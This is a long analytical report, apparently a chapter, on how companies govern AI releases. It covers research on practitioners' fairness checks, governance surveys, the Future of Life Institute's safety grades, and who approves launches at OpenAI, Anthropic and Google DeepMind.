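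Some managers see no need for outside help. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team and who said that problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about their companies' responsible AI teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team.

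### Harm as somebody else's problem

Engineers rarely build a whole AI system themselves. One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may put it into a product. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about this in 2023. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their findings, saying that people take responsibility for the parts they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain.

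*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found a similar attitude among AI developers. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury and ignored social and emotional effects. Even developers who were responsible in other respects placed the main responsibility on the user.

A hospital that adapts Larch and the model's developer might likewise each expect the other to test the adapted version. A contract or a law could assign that test to one of them. Legal duties seem to get engineers' attention, since the 2019 study also found that regulation forces developers to consider ethical issues and makes them more aware of these issues.

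### Checklists and codes of ethics

Checklists are an easy way to make builders stop and think before a launch. In 2020 Madaio, Wortman Vaughan, Stark and Wallach, all at Microsoft Research, used interviews and repeated rounds of joint design to develop a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from about a dozen companies. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), they wanted something more practical than the abstract principles that many organisations had published. They acknowledged that a procedure alone could not resolve conflicts between values.

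A checklist also has no effect if nobody has to use it. A data scientist interviewed by Deng and colleagues had written one to help product teams notice racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. Then a teammate suggested adding the questions to the company's privacy assessment, which every team already had to complete before launching a product. This worked, and people from other teams soon asked how they could contribute to fairness work. The data scientist had needed the privacy team's authority more than better questions. But the fairness questions now depended on a process designed for privacy, and the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last.

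Metcalf and colleagues warn that a checklist may create an "illusion of completion", in which people think they have dealt with ethics because they have ticked every box. Some of the ethics workers in Ali's study saw checklists more favourably. They thought a worrying answer could alert an expert, who would then talk to the team, though they didn't expect a checklist to fix anything by itself. On this view, a company needs somebody qualified to read the answers and follow them up.

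Codes of ethics require even less of the people who receive them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. A random half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations involving issues such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers.

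The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software made its cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not were willing to write such software.

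McNamara's experiment is limited evidence against codes. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement. The choices were hypothetical, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Several earlier studies in other fields found that people make fewer unethical choices when they have a code, though some found no effect. Still, the experiment suggests that a company shouldn't expect much from sending its developers a code.

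A vivid example might have more effect. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so the students who followed the news may already have been more careful.

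### Better data, reminders and advice

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of making engineers' work fairer. About 400 engineers built algorithms to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. Most were taking a university course in machine learning, where the task was a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer then applied their algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

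The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The first received training data with a realistic flaw in how its subjects had been selected. The registration of the trial, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the flaw as a selection bias against women.
- The second received data without this flaw.
- The third received the flawed data and a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased.
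- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for the flaw.

Flawed data caused most of the bias, and better data did the most to reduce it. About a third of that benefit came from a change in the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with good data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives, presumably because their effort was more likely to succeed.

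The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by making the errors less scattered. If an algorithm underrated women by five points on average and also made random errors in both directions, the reminder would mainly shrink the random errors and leave most of the five points in place. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could easily conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

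The technical guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it. As a group, engineers given the guide produced worse algorithms than those given only the reminder. A governance team that writes good technical guidance therefore can't assume that anyone will apply it. It might do better to spend its money on data, or to test whether each team has made the correction.

The researchers also compared engineers of different backgrounds and found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased algorithms. But two men were more likely to make the same errors than a man and a woman were, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair improved the results. Larch's developer might therefore gain little by replacing one reviewer with another from a different background, but combining their separate judgements could reduce the blind spots that each shares with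 similar people.

Many of the participants were still learning machine learning, and they worked alone on a small task. Professional teams working on a real product might respond differently to advice, particularly if a manager checked that they had followed it.

### Data scientists who trust their tools too much

Interpretability tools are meant to help data scientists understand why a model makes its predictions, typically through charts showing how much each piece of information, such as a person's age or education, affected the result. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) investigated whether data scientists could use two popular tools to find faults.

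Researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
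| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees into three groups that meant the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant information | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

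Participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some used the charts to explain problems away. One participant saw that the model strongly associated being 38 with a high income, had no idea why, and decided that it "makes sense".

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important information appeared to matter most. The second group had less confidence in the model but were about as likely to consider it ready for use. Across both groups, roughly two-thirds rated it as more ready than not. Many relied on intuition or past experience, and one said the performance figures seemed good enough to deploy the model and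 see if it worked.

No one's job depended on the survey answers, and participants could not explore the data themselves, so some might have been more careful before a real launch. But later research has strengthened the main finding. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with interpretability tools spent a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

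Experience seems to offer some protection, as more experienced data scientists were less willing to deploy the model with the nonsensical charts. After observing and interviewing 23 data scientists, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From Curiosity to Caution* that curiosity drove novices' use of these tools, while experts were more cautious. It may therefore be reasonable to choose a reviewer for their seniority, if that seniority comes from working with models.

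### Where accounts and behaviour differ

Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed considered data the best place to tackle unfairness, and among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 73% had collected more data. Cowgill's experimental results suggest that they were right. But the engineer who needs better data may not control the budget for it, so a product manager's spending decision could affect fairness more than anything the engineer does.

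The studies differ more on why checks fail. Interviewees mostly blamed deadlines, incentives and managers. The data scientists in Kaur's first study had no launch at stake and were working through questions designed to expose the faults, yet they missed most of them. Giving builders more time and freeing them from commercial pressure would probably improve their checks, but it would not make them reliable judges.

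The findings about tools also conflict. Large majorities of those asked in Holstein and colleagues' survey wanted software to help them design tests, find more examples of a known problem or pool knowledge with other teams. These tools differ from the ones in Kaur's experiments and may well be useful. But practitioners' enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence that it works, because Kaur's participants were confident even while making mistakes.

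The experiments also didn't test the problem that interviewees described most vividly, which is who has the authority to stop a release. McNamara, Cowgill and Kaur changed only what individuals knew or what they had to work with. To learn whether authority makes a difference, researchers could give some review teams the power to block simulated launches, give others only the right to advise, and compare how many faulty products are released in each group.

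### From fairness to dangerous capabilities

The people who agreed to these interviews were probably unusual. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity, and thought their interviewees might be especially motivated to improve fairness. If so, ordinary teams may have done even less checking than those interviewed. But people frustrated with their employers may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are.

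Frontier developers also differ from the companies in these studies. Most have separate testing teams with technical skills, so their main safety checks are less likely to depend on volunteers or on the builders' own assurances. There is less reason to expect these teams to be free of launch pressure or to have enough authority. A frontier model earns far more than a fairness tool could save, and a tester who finds a dangerous ability in Larch two days before its launch would face much the same choice as Dave.

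Discovering a fault late would also be worse with a model that helps to make biological weapons than with a captioning system. A company can correct a captioning system after customers complain that it misidentifies people, but if it waits for complaints about the weapons model, it may learn of its mistake only after an attack.

AI agents that write and run tests could ease the shortage of time. They might also let a governance team examine a model without its builders' help. But someone would still have to judge the agents' findings, and a long, polished report could inspire unearned confidence, as the charts did in Kaur and colleagues' study.

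A developer could measure this risk using the same method. Before the reviewers receive a test report on Larch, internal auditors could give them a practice copy with six planted errors and count how many they find. If the reviewers found only two or three, the company would have good reason to add a second, independent test before relying on their approval.

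## Surveys and scorecards: who holds the job and whether promises are kept

The 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed described what it was like to do ethics work without authority, but 25 interviews cannot show how many companies have an ethics team or which department it belongs to. That requires asking hundreds of organisations the same questions, which surveys of ordinary companies do fairly well. There are too few frontier developers for a useful survey, so researchers have graded them one by one, mostly on what they publish.

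### Privacy, legal and IT departments

IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Fuelle and Sentinella (2025), in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance. Among organisations that already used AI, the figure was close to 90%. These departments most often had the main responsibility:

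| Department | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

Half of the organisations had therefore given the job to people who mainly deal with law, privacy or ethics. Very few had a separate department for AI governance. The list of departments had no entry for data science. Product development, probably the closest match, led in fewer than 5% of organisations.

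Data scientists may still have a part in the checks, because "AI governance" also covers writing policies, training staff and keeping up with the law. A privacy office could be formally in charge of governance while engineers do all the testing. The published results include no figures on who runs the tests or who can block a release.

The case studies that accompany the survey show how companies divide the work. At Mastercard, a core team that includes lawyers, compliance officers and data scientists screens AI projects, and a council of senior leaders reviews any that might be high risk. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council. At TELUS, a Canadian communications company, any employee can join a "Purple Team" that attacks new AI tools before their release and suggests fixes. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and none describes a system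 that failed its checks and was released anyway.

A department may also get the job for reasons unrelated to how well it would do it, so the popularity of an arrangement is weak evidence that it works. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department was the first to notice the legal implications of more advanced AI. After the chief technology officer left, the AI governance programme gradually moved from IT towards privacy and compliance. Fuelle and Sentinella suspect that executives elsewhere put AI governance in whichever of their own departments is most convenient.

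Privacy's share is probably too high as well. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, admitted in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". They are more likely than others to work somewhere with a privacy department and to know what it does. Also, 65% of the organisations were headquartered in North America.

Most of the teams were small, and 78% of respondents said their organisation would need between one and ten people for AI governance over the next year. Only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no more staff, yet just 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. Nearly two-thirds of respondents considered the budget too small. A team of five could write a testing policy for a company with 10,000 employees, but it could not test every system itself and would have to rely on the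 builders' test results.

Teams have probably grown since then. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, cites an estimate from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI that the number of AI governance roles rose by 17% in 2025. Another IAPP survey, reported that year in the *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), drew more than 600 responses, but it covers digital governance as a whole. Ownership still seems unsettled. BSI, a British standards body, finds limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI. Some are creating a chief AI officer, while others leave AI to business units or committees.

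### Senior leaders and fewer problems

According to Fuelle and Sentinella, companies tend to start by giving AI governance to existing employees, and later put senior managers and executives in charge. They write that the data suggest this second step "leads to fewer issues" with using AI and reporting on its governance. If they are right, a company could improve its checks just by giving the job to someone more senior.

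Some of the figures support this. Where a senior vice-president was the highest-ranking person in AI governance, 71% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, compared with 52% of all respondents. These organisations were also more likely to have an AI governance committee (59%, compared with 39% overall).

But confidence did not rise steadily with rank. Only 52% of respondents were confident at organisations where the highest-ranking person was a chief officer of some kind, compared with 58% where that person was an ordinary manager. Fuelle and Sentinella associate chief officers with less mature programmes.

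Company size could explain much of this. A small firm may have nobody between its chief executive and its analysts, so a chief officer takes on AI governance by default. Senior vice-presidents mostly work at large companies, which can also afford more lawyers. In the survey, about 67% of the organisations where a senior vice-president led AI governance had annual revenue of $1 billion or more, compared with about 42% of those where a chief officer led it.

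An example with invented numbers shows how company size alone could produce the gap. Suppose 80% of large companies and 40% of small ones are confident, whoever is in charge. If three-quarters of the companies led by senior vice-presidents are large, 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70% will be confident. If a quarter of those led by chief officers are large, 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50% will be. The gap is 20 percentage points, slightly wider than the real one of 19, even though seniority has no effect.

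Causation could also run the other way, since a company whose programme is going well may promote the person who runs it. IAPP questioned each respondent once, so its data cannot show which came first.

Confidence is a poor measure of success. The AI Act was not yet in force in spring 2024, so nobody had complied with it. Respondents might also have felt confident because they knew little about what the law would require. About half named a lack of understanding of those obligations within their organisation as a challenge.

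Fuelle and Sentinella use the same question to conclude that privacy and ethics departments are probably better choices to lead AI governance, and that IT and internal audit are poor ones. Confidence was 67% where privacy was in charge, 74% for ethics and compliance, and 36% for IT. But organisations where ethics and compliance was in charge averaged 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 across the survey, so size may again be part of the explanation.

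The evidence against internal audit is even weaker. It rests on the 38% of respondents from organisations led by internal audit who were not confident at all. The other percentages for this group are all multiples of one-eighth, so it probably had eight respondents, and 38% would be three people. An auditor who doubts that the company is complying with the law may also be doing the job properly.

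### A panel of twelve

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, produced with Boston Consulting Group, asked a much smaller group of 12 academics and practitioners whether one specific function should manage responsible AI (RAI), rather than many functions and business units. Half agreed or strongly agreed. In their written comments, however, 11 of the 12 mentioned central management, and 11 wanted some combination of central and local control.

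The two results are compatible because most of the panel did not want to make the choice the question offered. They generally wanted a central team to write the standards, provide expertise and be accountable for the whole effort, while project teams applied the standards. Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership disagreed strongly with centralisation, arguing that a single procedure can hinder complex projects and that everyone in the development chain should be involved.

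Of the five jobs, most of the panel would do the standard-writing centrally and much of the everyday checking locally. Their comments are less helpful on who should block a release. The article's recommendations come closer to an answer, and include a warning that a central team without clear decision rights will have responsibility but no authority. Dave, the former ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study, feared much the same.

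The panel's reasons are worth considering, but its percentages should carry almost no weight, because twelve people cannot show what experts in general believe. One different answer would have moved the result by eight percentage points. Even with a random sample of twelve experts, a six–six split would be consistent with true support of anywhere between about 21% and 79%. The organisers chose this panel rather than sampling at random, and at least two members led responsible AI at their companies, which may have made a central team more appealing.

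### Grades for nine developers

A frontier developer's employees could answer a survey like IAPP's, but outsiders would want to compare their answers with other evidence. Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to do something like this. The latest edition is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July. The grading worked as follows:

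1. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. They read system cards, company policies, research papers and news reports published up to 3 June 2026.
2. They sent each company a 35-question survey about matters it might not have disclosed, such as the financial ties between the company and the outsiders who test its models.
3. Seven outside experts studied the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Each expert decided how much weight an indicator deserved.
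4. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall grade.

Two of the domains bear most directly on internal governance:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Overall | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ | Yes |
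| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

The governance grade is narrower than its name suggests. One of its four indicators covers whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and the other three cover whistleblowing. Anthropic's B is therefore weak evidence of who approves its releases, though good whistleblower protection would help a tester whose warning had been ignored.

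The safety frameworks grade relates more directly to the release decision. SaferAI, a research nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of these frameworks, devised the grade's four indicators. They cover whether a company looks for risks systematically, whether it has measurable thresholds that trigger a response, what it does to reduce the risks, and how it governs the process, including whether each risk has a clear owner and whether anyone independent provides oversight.

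SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. It also shared its underlying evidence with the Future of Life Institute, whose panel then did its own scoring. Similar marks for a company from the two organisations are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear, because both could miss the same thing, as could three checks on Larch that all rely on one set of hacking challenges.

The written recommendations show who is in charge better than the grades do. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a danger threshold to the decision to deploy. A company can therefore earn one of the index's three highest grades while its executives keep the final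 say over a release.

The grades are also less precise than they look. Not every expert graded every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means the experts agreed that a company was mediocre or were split. Some indicators have little to do with pre-release checks, such as whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe.

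### Promises that change

Comparing a company's conduct with its published policy is the simplest way to check whether it keeps its promises, but this works badly if the company can rewrite the policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Some of these companies now make their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

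Suppose that, a week before testing Larch, its developer raised the hacking threshold from eight hours to 16. Larch might then pass, and the company would appear to have kept its word to anyone who didn't compare the release with last year's policy. A scorecard therefore has to track changes to promises as well as breaches.

A developer can have good reasons to change its policy. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, or a new safeguard may make an old restriction unnecessary. But a developer that changes a threshold and publishes its reasons before testing a model deserves more trust than one that changes it after seeing the model's score.

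Comparing editions of the index can show whether a company is improving, but the comparison isn't exact. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and a C in the next. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. OpenAI's lower grade could therefore reflect these changes to the index as well as any change in how the company checks its models.

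### Credit for publishing

The grades rest largely on public policies, research, news reports and companies' own disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. The institute cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

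A scorecard based on documents can give a lower grade to the more careful company. Suppose experts agree on ten checks that every developer should carry out. Larch's developer carries out six and publishes all of them. A rival carries out nine but publishes only three, perhaps because its lawyers are cautious. The scorecard would give Larch's developer six out of ten and the rival three.

The four companies that did not answer the index's survey all received an overall grade of D- or F. They may well have weaker safety practices, and Z.ai got a D- even though it answered. But not answering also lowers a grade, because it leaves the experts with less evidence in several domains and because answering is itself one of the indicators. One domain, worth a sixth of the overall grade, measures how openly companies share information.

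The Future of Life Institute rewards openness partly on purpose. It wants to make companies' practices visible so that they will compete to improve them, and outsiders can't check unpublished tests. That is a good reason to praise a company for disclosure, but the resulting grade doesn't measure how well the company tests its models.

Expectations about disclosure also vary between countries. American companies often publish voluntary policies, while Chinese companies may do more of their safety work in response to laws and official guidance. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits. The summary should reduce that bias, but it can't replace evidence about what happens inside Alibaba or DeepSeek before a release.

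Published documents can be misleading about a company's internal governance. A company gains credit for announcing a safety committee but would probably lose credit for admitting that executives had overruled it twice, so it has a reason to publish the organisation chart and keep the minutes private. For example, the experts thought Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but the institute also had evidence that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways.

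Journalists and whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps, but only for some companies. It would be more reliable to ask every developer how many releases its reviewers tried to delay, restrict or cancel in the past year, and how often an executive overruled them. An outside auditor with access to the company's records would need to confirm the answers, because a developer could otherwise improve its figures by discouraging reviewers from writing down their objections.

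## Company documents: who approves a release at the leading developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks, and the first two describe in some detail how a release is approved. Outsiders can read the rules on who may overrule a safety reviewer, but they cannot yet count how often an executive has done so. The documents establish only formal authority, and an adviser with no vote may still have their advice followed every time.

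The companies revise their frameworks often, so the version matters. A page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December lists version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April. OpenAI's framework is older, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels it describes. When OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached one of those levels, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

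### OpenAI: a group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Its purpose is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before launching it. A model that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

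If Larch were an OpenAI model, it would go through these steps:

1. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of Larch that almost never refuses a request. OpenAI has decided beforehand which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold.
2. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether Larch has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
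3. If Larch has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more restricted launch.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.

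After that, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision "where necessary". But OpenAI does not promise to tell the board about a launch beforehand, so a reversal could come after the launch. That might be good enough for a model on OpenAI's own servers, which the company can switch off, but it would be useless for one that anybody could download.

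OpenAI also does not say who does the testing, beyond a reference to "our team". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) quotes a job listing that makes a head of preparedness responsible for carrying out the framework's technical work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains. Either way, OpenAI could move the testing to another team without breaking any commitment in the framework.

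OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI removed from the older document in 2025. But it refers readers to the older document for the details of who approves a launch. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework in May, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

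The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the standard itself, subject only to the board. The Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed change to the *Preparedness Framework*, and its recommendation then follows the same process as a launch. If Larch failed its test, the person who wanted to sell it could also approve a more lenient threshold. The Columbia investigation criticised a programme for deciding its own margins, and the same criticism would apply here.

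### Anthropic: two people approve, and sometimes the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts a member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy. This officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, and approves the company's regular Risk Reports together with the chief executive.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. In-house experts assess the dangers and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. Once they approve the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders and helps choose the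 company's directors.

Anthropic does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or say who appoints the officer and who can dismiss them. Both gaps could matter a great deal. An officer whom the chief executive could easily replace would have a much weaker veto than one who answered to the Trust.

Anthropic also does not issue a Risk Report with each release. If Larch were ready two months after the last report, the officer would still have to approve the launch, and Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis if the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors. But the internal critique and the notice to the board and the Trust are steps for Risk Reports, and Anthropic lists no equivalent steps for a launch between reports, apart from regular briefings for the Trust.

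Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is involved in most of the five jobs. The officer can propose changes to the standard, helps judge the results, can withhold approval, and receives reports from employees who think the company has broken the policy. As a precaution, employees can also report to an executive who does not work under the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer's conduct. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The firm does not judge whether the decisions were good, so a reckless release would pass if the company had followed those procedures.

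Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had amended it four more times by July. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The biggest change in the new version is that it separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do the latter on its own.

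Some later amendments changed who can review Anthropic's Risk Reports. In April the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic narrowed the group of employees who must receive the fully unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, saying that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The Trust can therefore examine reports more closely, but fewer employees may be able to spot an error.

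Changing the policy involves more people at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The chief executive and the officer propose a change, but the board has to approve it after consulting the Trust. This is an advantage, although the approved standard leaves much open to interpretation. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It now mostly asks for a "strong argument" that a danger is under control. That avoids tying the company to an obsolete test, but staff may have to decide what counts as a failure after seeing the score. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are good enough.

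The companies' policies also cover different dangers. Anthropic's has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that might sabotage the people relying on them, and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking, so Larch's hacking score could trigger a formal step at OpenAI but not, on its own, under Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic has other rules on misuse.

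### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. When a model reaches one of these levels, its team prepares safeguards and then a safety case. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available.

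Much depends on who sits on that body and on whether it can act independently of the executives, which the Future of Life Institute found unclear. A committee of product executives and a committee of safety researchers would probably judge the same safety case differently. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the latest update but calls its new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The restriction to general availability may also matter, since companies often give a model to selected customers first.

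Microsoft has described a more unusual arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that reviewed models before their first release if they crossed certain thresholds. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Microsoft's statement and criticizes the company for publishing neither the thresholds nor the results of any review. Requiring a second company's approval could be valuable because people outside the developer would have to agree to a launch, but Microsoft had an interest in selling OpenAI's models.

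The Future of Life Institute found no comparable procedure at xAI. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. It also notes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's. Such borrowing spreads good ideas quickly, but if one company's list omits a danger, the others' lists may omit it too.

Set against the five jobs, the three most detailed frameworks look like this:

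| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Safety Advisory Group reviews changes, chief executive decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, board approves | The company itself |
| Running the test | "Our team", not named; outsiders in some cases | In-house experts; outsiders "as appropriate" | Teams preparing the safety case |
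| Judging the result | Safety Advisory Group advises, chief executive accepts the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A "corporate governance body" |
| Blocking the release | Chief executive; board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; no stated rule if they disagree | The same body, by withholding approval |
| Checking the checkers | Legal and compliance reviews; no named auditor of release decisions | Yearly outside review of procedure; outside review of some Risk Reports | Limited outside accountability, according to a critic |

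### Advice or a decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's account of how each kind of harm could occur and decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework. It can only advise on the release itself. OpenAI says its leadership can act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

The rule against filibustering is sensible because, without it, a committee could hold up harmless products for months by failing to reach a conclusion. Making one person responsible also fits the Frontier Model Forum's advice to designate a decision-maker, and it means nobody at OpenAI could plausibly blame the committee if Larch caused a disaster.

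The group's independence is harder to defend. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed, so anyone who wants a second term depends on the person whose launch they may have opposed. The chair can make the final decision on the group's behalf. Because its members are company leaders, the group is also unlikely to be as independent of the launch schedule as the Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to be.

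If the group advised a four-week delay for Larch and the chief executive launched it anyway, OpenAI would keep a record of the group's reasoning. Employees could ask for a summary of its recommendation, and the board could demand an explanation. The chief executive would face some consequences inside the company but perhaps none outside it, because the public might never learn of the disagreement. OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the group's advice.

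Anthropic's system looks stronger on paper because the safety officer approves decisions instead of just commenting on them. If the chief executive and the safety officer must both agree, either can stop a launch. But with no rule for a disagreement, the chief executive might prevail, and the officer's role would then in effect be advisory.

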